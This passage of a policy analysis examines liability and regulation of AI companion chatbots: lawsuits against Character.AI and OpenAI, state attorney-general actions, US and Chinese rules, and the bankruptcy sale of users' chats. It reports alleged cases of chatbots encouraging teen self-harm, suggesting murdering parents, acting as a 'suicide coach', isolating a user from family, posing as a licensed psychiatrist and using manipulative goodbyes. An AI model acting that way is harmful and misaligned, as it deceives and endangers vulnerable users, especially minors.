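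Conway was ruling on a motion to dismiss, so she had to assume that the plaintiff's account was true. She didn't find that the app was defective or that it caused Sewell's death, and other judges can disagree with her. But the ruling made such cases more expensive to defend. Suppose, with invented numbers, that juries would side with one family in three and award $30 million. If one case in ten survives a motion to dismiss, the company should expect to pay $1 million on average per case filed. If six in ten do, the average rises to $6 million, plus several years of legal fees.

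In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed in principle to settle this case and several others. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the claims included negligence, wrongful death, deceptive trade practices and product liability. In one case, a chatbot allegedly encouraged a 17-year-old to self-harm and suggested that murdering parents was a reasonable response to limits on screen time. The companies didn't disclose the terms, and the court filings contain no admission of liability. No jury has therefore decided whether Character.AI's design caused any of these deaths or injuries, and rivals can't tell how much the missing safeguards cost the company.

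Google's settlement may worry large companies more than Character.AI's. Google never ran the app, but the families' lawyers argued that it was responsible because the founders had developed the underlying technology while working there. A company that licenses a start-up's model or hires its founders now has to consider whether it could also be sued.

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, have also sued OpenAI, claiming that ChatGPT acted as a "suicide coach". Another suit alleges that it goaded a 23-year-old graduate student in Texas into ignoring his family before he killed himself. OpenAI has denied that its products were responsible for Raine's death. The Texas claim comes closest to covering the slow harm of attachment to a chatbot, because it concerns a user's growing distance from his relatives. But his relatives are suing over his death, and someone who merely lost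 touch with friends would find it much harder to bring a case.

An android would be more clearly a product than a chatbot is, because it has a manufactured body. But if it gave dangerous advice, a court would face the same question about its words that Conway faced about a chatbot's.

### States as plaintiffs

A family suing over a death has to prove that a chatbot caused it. A state can often avoid having to prove causation, because consumer protection laws let it seek a penalty for each deceptive or unfair act, regardless of what happened afterwards.

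State attorneys general began with warnings. In August 2025, 44 of them promised to use "every facet of our authority" to protect children, in a letter to companies including Meta, OpenAI, Chai and Character.AI published by their national association, NAAG (2025). They ended the letter by saying that companies that knowingly harmed children would "answer for it", as quoted in eWEEK's *US State Officials Issue AI Giants Ultimatum over Teen Deaths*. Another letter, published by the Iowa Attorney General that December, raised concerns with 13 companies about chatbots that flatter users.

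Kentucky sued Character.AI on 8 January 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids' Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) describes the case as the first brought by a state over chatbot harm to children. According to a law firm's summary, Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *Kentucky Attorney General Files Lawsuit Against Character AI*, the state alleges that the company failed to check ages or obtain parents' consent, and that it trained its language model on users' data. Legal Reader reports that Kentucky wants at least $2,000 per violation. No court has ruled on the allegations. Character.AI replied that it had gone "much further than the law requires" by ending open-ended chat for minors, and it is probably right that the law required much less.

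Such a claim could exceed the $44.7 million in cash that the winning bidders offered for Character.AI's assets. About 2.1 million American accounts on Character.AI belong to people who registered as minors. Kentucky has a little over 1% of the country's population, which suggests roughly 28,000 of those accounts are there. If a court counted each account as one violation, the penalty would be $56 million, though a court might count violations very differently. The state wouldn't have to show that any child had been harmed.

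Pennsylvania sued Character.AI on 1 May 2026. According to CBS News, the state alleges that one of the app's characters claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist and gave a fake Pennsylvania licence number. This complaint is narrower than Kentucky's and easier to prove, because a transcript would show whether the character made the claim. Character.AI could still dispute whether a company is responsible for what a fictional character says about itself.

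New York's attorney general tested Character.AI's app instead of relying on users' complaints. *Character.AI Could Sell Millions of Private Chats* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the office recorded 669 harmful interactions in 50 hours on accounts registered to children aged 12 to 15. The company disputed the office's account of its safety practices. The meaning of the results depends largely on whether the tests took place before or after November 2025, when the company was supposed to have ended open-ended chat on such accounts.

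Disney got Character.AI to remove Disney characters much faster. The Kentucky Attorney General's complaint quotes a letter in which Disney demanded their removal and alleged that some of the chatbots were "sexually exploitive". Character.AI said it had removed them. It had little basis to refuse, because American copyright law allows large damages for copying a character without permission and doesn't require proof that anyone was hurt.

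Attorneys general can also press a company that needs something from them. In September 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware were reviewing OpenAI's plans to restructure its business, according to Insurance Journal's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025). They wrote to OpenAI's board about its chatbot's interactions with children, and California's Rob Bonta said the company should verify users' ages. Within four months, OpenAI had introduced software that estimates whether a user is a minor. It also needed the software for its planned erotica, so the states' influence is hard to measure, but their review gave OpenAI a reason to listen that small companion companies don't have.

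### What the statutes require

California and New York have passed laws about AI companions. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal have proposed a stricter federal law, the GUARD Act. The Federal Trade Commission has ordered Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to answer questions.

| Measure | Whom it covers | Main duties | Penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | Systems that give human-like replies, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship | Tell users who might be misled that it is an AI; publish a protocol for suicidal users; remind known minors every three hours to take a break | Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation | In force since January 2026 |
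| New York, Article 47 | Systems that remember users, ask unprompted questions about emotions and keep up a personal dialogue | Have a protocol for suicidal users; remind users every three hours that it isn't human | Up to $15,000 a day | In force since November 2025 |
| GUARD Act | Chatbots designed to simulate friendship, companionship or therapy | Verify users' ages; keep minors off companions; disclose every 30 minutes that it is an AI | Up to $100,000 per violation | A bill, introduced in October 2025 |
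| FTC orders | Seven named companies | Explain how they test companions, protect children and make money from engagement | Fines only for failing to answer | Issued in September 2025 |

The definitions in the two state laws Rijo compares also create incentives. New York's law covers only systems that meet all three parts of its test, so a company could avoid it by removing the unprompted questions about users' feelings. The companion would be less intrusive, but the company would no longer have to prepare for suicidal users. Both laws exempt customer-service bots and systems marketed for efficiency or technical help. A general assistant such as ChatGPT might therefore fall outside New York's law even though some users love it. Neither definition depends on whether the system runs on a phone, so a talking android could qualify as a companion.

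California also exempts characters in video games, but only if they stick to the game and can't discuss mental health, self-harm or sex. Those limits rule out almost every product that people use for company, so companies tempted to call their companions games would rarely qualify.

Companies can easily meet the duties in force. A reminder every three hours and a link to a crisis line take little computing and drive away few customers. An early version of California's SB 243 would also have restricted unpredictable rewards and other features that encourage excessive use, but legislators removed that part before passing the bill. The governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed another bill that would have kept many companions away from children. SB 243 as passed sets a minimum for how companies treat users in crisis but barely changes their incentive to hold users' attention.

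Even so, the penalties could frighten a small company into complying. New York's maximum comes to about $5.5 million a year, roughly Character.AI's revenue in a good month. But two days of fines at that rate would take everything the average companion app outside the top-earning tenth made in the first half of 2025. The state would have to notice such apps first, though, and many have owners in other countries.

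The GUARD Act would cost companies much more, because they would have to verify adults' ages too, and some adults would leave. But verifying ages would no longer put a company at a competitive disadvantage, since every seller would face the same rule. The act is still a bill, so it costs companies nothing yet. The FTC's orders don't require companies to change anything either, but the companies' answers could later help the agency bring a case.

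Bloomberg Government's legal analysis *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) notes that several companies had begun to change their policies to prepare for investigations. Further chatbot safety laws in California, Colorado, New York and Connecticut take effect on 1 January 2027, according to the Oregon Attorney General's *AG on AI selling user conversations* (2026).

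### What happened when China regulated the product

China has come closest to testing whether a government can override consumer demand. In December 2025 its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published draft rules for services that imitate a person's character and ways of thinking and speaking, and that interact with users emotionally. Rules on such services took effect on 15 July 2026.

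The draft reached much further into the design of companions than the American laws do:

- Companies could not make it a design goal to replace users' social lives, control their minds or get them addicted.
- They had to look out for signs of dependence, and a human had to take over if a user spoke of committing suicide.
- After two hours of continuous use, the app had to suggest a break.
- Minors needed a guardian's consent before using a service for emotional companionship.
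- The app had to stop when a user asked to leave, which would rule out the manipulative goodbyes that De Freitas and his colleagues found in five companion apps.
- A service with a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users had to pass a security assessment.

Ahead of the rules, ByteDance and Alibaba decided to disable the humanlike custom agents in their AI products, the South China Morning Post reported in July 2026. The draft rules allowed adults to have companions, so unless the final version was stricter, the two companies gave up more than they had to. They could afford to because both earn most of their money elsewhere. A company in that position may find it cheaper to drop a feature than to monitor millions of users for signs of dependence and answer to the regulator for every mistake.

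The withdrawals therefore show that regulation can outweigh demand for companies that have other businesses and can't avoid the regulator. They are much weaker evidence about companies that have no other business. Xingye, a Chinese app made by the AI company MiniMax, is built for conversation with characters, so MiniMax can't withdraw that feature without closing the app. MiniMax also makes Talkie, which it offers abroad, where the Chinese rules don't apply.

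It is also unclear where users went after the withdrawals. Some may have moved to dedicated apps that comply with the rules, which would be close to what the regulator wanted. Others may have kept confiding in the same assistant without a named character, as the participant in *Before Bringing It Up* did. People with some technical skill could run one of the free Chinese models at home and write the character themselves, beyond the reach of any rule about breaks or guardians.

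Data from the companies and app stores could separate these possibilities. Dedicated apps should have gained users in July and August 2026 if people moved to them, while the assistants should have recorded about as many late-night personal conversations as before if people stayed. A large fall in both would be the best evidence that the rules reduced use instead of moving it. Even if the rules did reduce use in China, they might achieve less elsewhere, because China's government has more control than American states do over which apps people can easily install.

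The rules haven't stopped UBTech from taking orders for its companion androids, but the draft forbade services from imitating an elderly user's relatives. If the regulator applied such a ban to robots, UBTech couldn't sell an elderly woman an android that looked and talked like her absent son.

### Who may own the conversations

When Character.AI put its business up for sale, it included its records of users' chats with its characters. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026) puts the number of American accounts at more than 21 million. The data links each chat to a profile and an IP address, and includes risk scores that the company gave to users it had flagged. Identifying users at risk is a safeguard, but a bankrupt company may try to sell the results.

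American bankruptcy law lets a company sell personal data if its own privacy policy allows the sale. Otherwise, the court must first hear from an independent privacy ombudsman. In its policy, Character.AI told users that "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration", but also that it could disclose their data in a sale of the business. The states relied on the first passage, and the company relied on the second. *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026) reports that the judge declined on 30 October to require an ombudsman and only encouraged the company to consider one. *US Attorneys General Oppose Character.AI Sale of Millions of Private Chats* (Jolyen, 2026) reports that the court has since ordered one.

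Character.AI signed a contract with Smirks and Pangs on 16 November. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, found that Character.AI's promises in the contract about users' consent, age checks and dealings with regulators would all lapse when the sale closed. The buyer made no commitments about privacy or safety after that date. The contract also required a court order letting the data move without further consent, and a finding that the buyer was not liable for "any user interactions" before the sale.

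Forty-two attorneys general, from 41 states and the District of Columbia, objected to the sale. According to Athrappully (2026), in *We Do Not Sell Your Personal Information*, they mainly argued that a bankrupt company must still manage its property as state law requires, and that a federal law on children's privacy generally forbids companies from disclosing the data of children under 13 without a parent's consent. The states also complained that bidders had received information about the company's safety failures that neither the court nor users had seen. Connecticut's attorney general, William Tong, called the sale a "guise to eviscerate legal liability", Ryan reports.

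The objection achieved part of what the states wanted. Character.AI had tried to keep the buyer's backer secret, but the judge accepted the opening bid only on condition that the company name the backer. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, identifies it as Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm. When Character.AI announced the auction result on 2 December, it said that no under-18s' accounts or data would go to the buyer. The states had been objecting to the sale of those records about a week earlier, so their pressure probably led the company to exclude them.

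The concession cost the buyer little, though, because minors made up only about a tenth of the American accounts and had been unable to chat freely for a year. The exclusion also depends on the age users gave. Infobae (2026) notes that the states' figure of 2.1 million covers people who declared an age under 18, so a 14-year-old who claimed to be 20 would have their chats transferred with the adults'. Someone who used the app at 16 and has since turned 18 may also have their chats transferred.

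Adults' chats about self-harm, eating disorders and illness are still part of the sale. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* denies that this is a sale "to a data buyer", because the new owner will run the service and users need their histories. This is reasonable, since an attached user might be more upset to lose a character than to have its records transferred. But it only justifies transferring the data of people who want to keep their accounts. The company could ask everyone else first, or delete their records.

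American attorneys general can't do much for users in other countries. Infobae, citing the news site Rest of World, reports that 55% of the app's downloads came from developing economies. Anita Gurumurthy, who directs the Indian organisation IT for Change, wants Indian law to require notice before such a transfer so that users can delete their data.

The company plans to complete the sale around 31 December. The four states' new laws take effect on 1 January, and the new owner will have to comply with them even if the court protects it from claims about what happened before the sale.

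### Who ends up paying

Liability deters people only if they expect to pay it. Character.AI's founders returned to Google two months before Garcia sued. She also sued them personally, but nobody outside the settlement knows whether they paid anything. The employees who became shareholders after the founders left had less say in the app's launch but will probably lose more from its failure. Other founders might conclude that growing fast and leaving early is profitable.

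A court order protecting the new owner from old claims would weaken the deterrent further, because the product could keep earning money free of those claims. But the protection also has a benefit, because buyers would offer less without it, and the money from the sale goes to creditors, who may include people with claims against the company. The bigger problem is that the contract doesn't require any safeguards from the buyer in return.

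Liability has changed design mostly where the company has money and a court can easily recognize the harm. Most of the changes at the large companies concern children in sexual conversations and users who mention suicide, two cases that fit this description. In terms of the earlier example, expected liability for those harms has probably risen above the level at which a company is careful whatever its rivals do. Expected liability is probably still near zero for an adult who gradually replaces friends with a companion. No American law in force would make a company reduce the warmth or neediness of its characters for that adult, and only China's draft attempted to do so.

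Character.AI's app, the best-known companion, will stay on the market despite the lawsuits if the court approves the sale. Teenagers also had many alternatives after it set an age limit. Rijo cites a count by Deepsee.io, last updated in July 2026, of 4,346 companion apps, 60% of which had an app-store rating that allowed minors to use them. More than a thousand on Apple's store carried the 4+ rating, meant for apps with nothing objectionable. The count doesn't show how many teenagers moved from Character.AI to another app, but the ratings on most of these apps wouldn't have stopped them.

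Developers supply the information behind those age ratings, and some give different answers to different stores. Of 306 companion apps available on both Google Play and Apple's App Store, 106 were open to minors on Google Play but rated 17+ by Apple. Prosecutors would need years to sue thousands of tiny companies, many of which couldn't pay a judgment. Apple and Google could compare their ratings quickly, and they have a lot to lose if a court holds them responsible for the differences.
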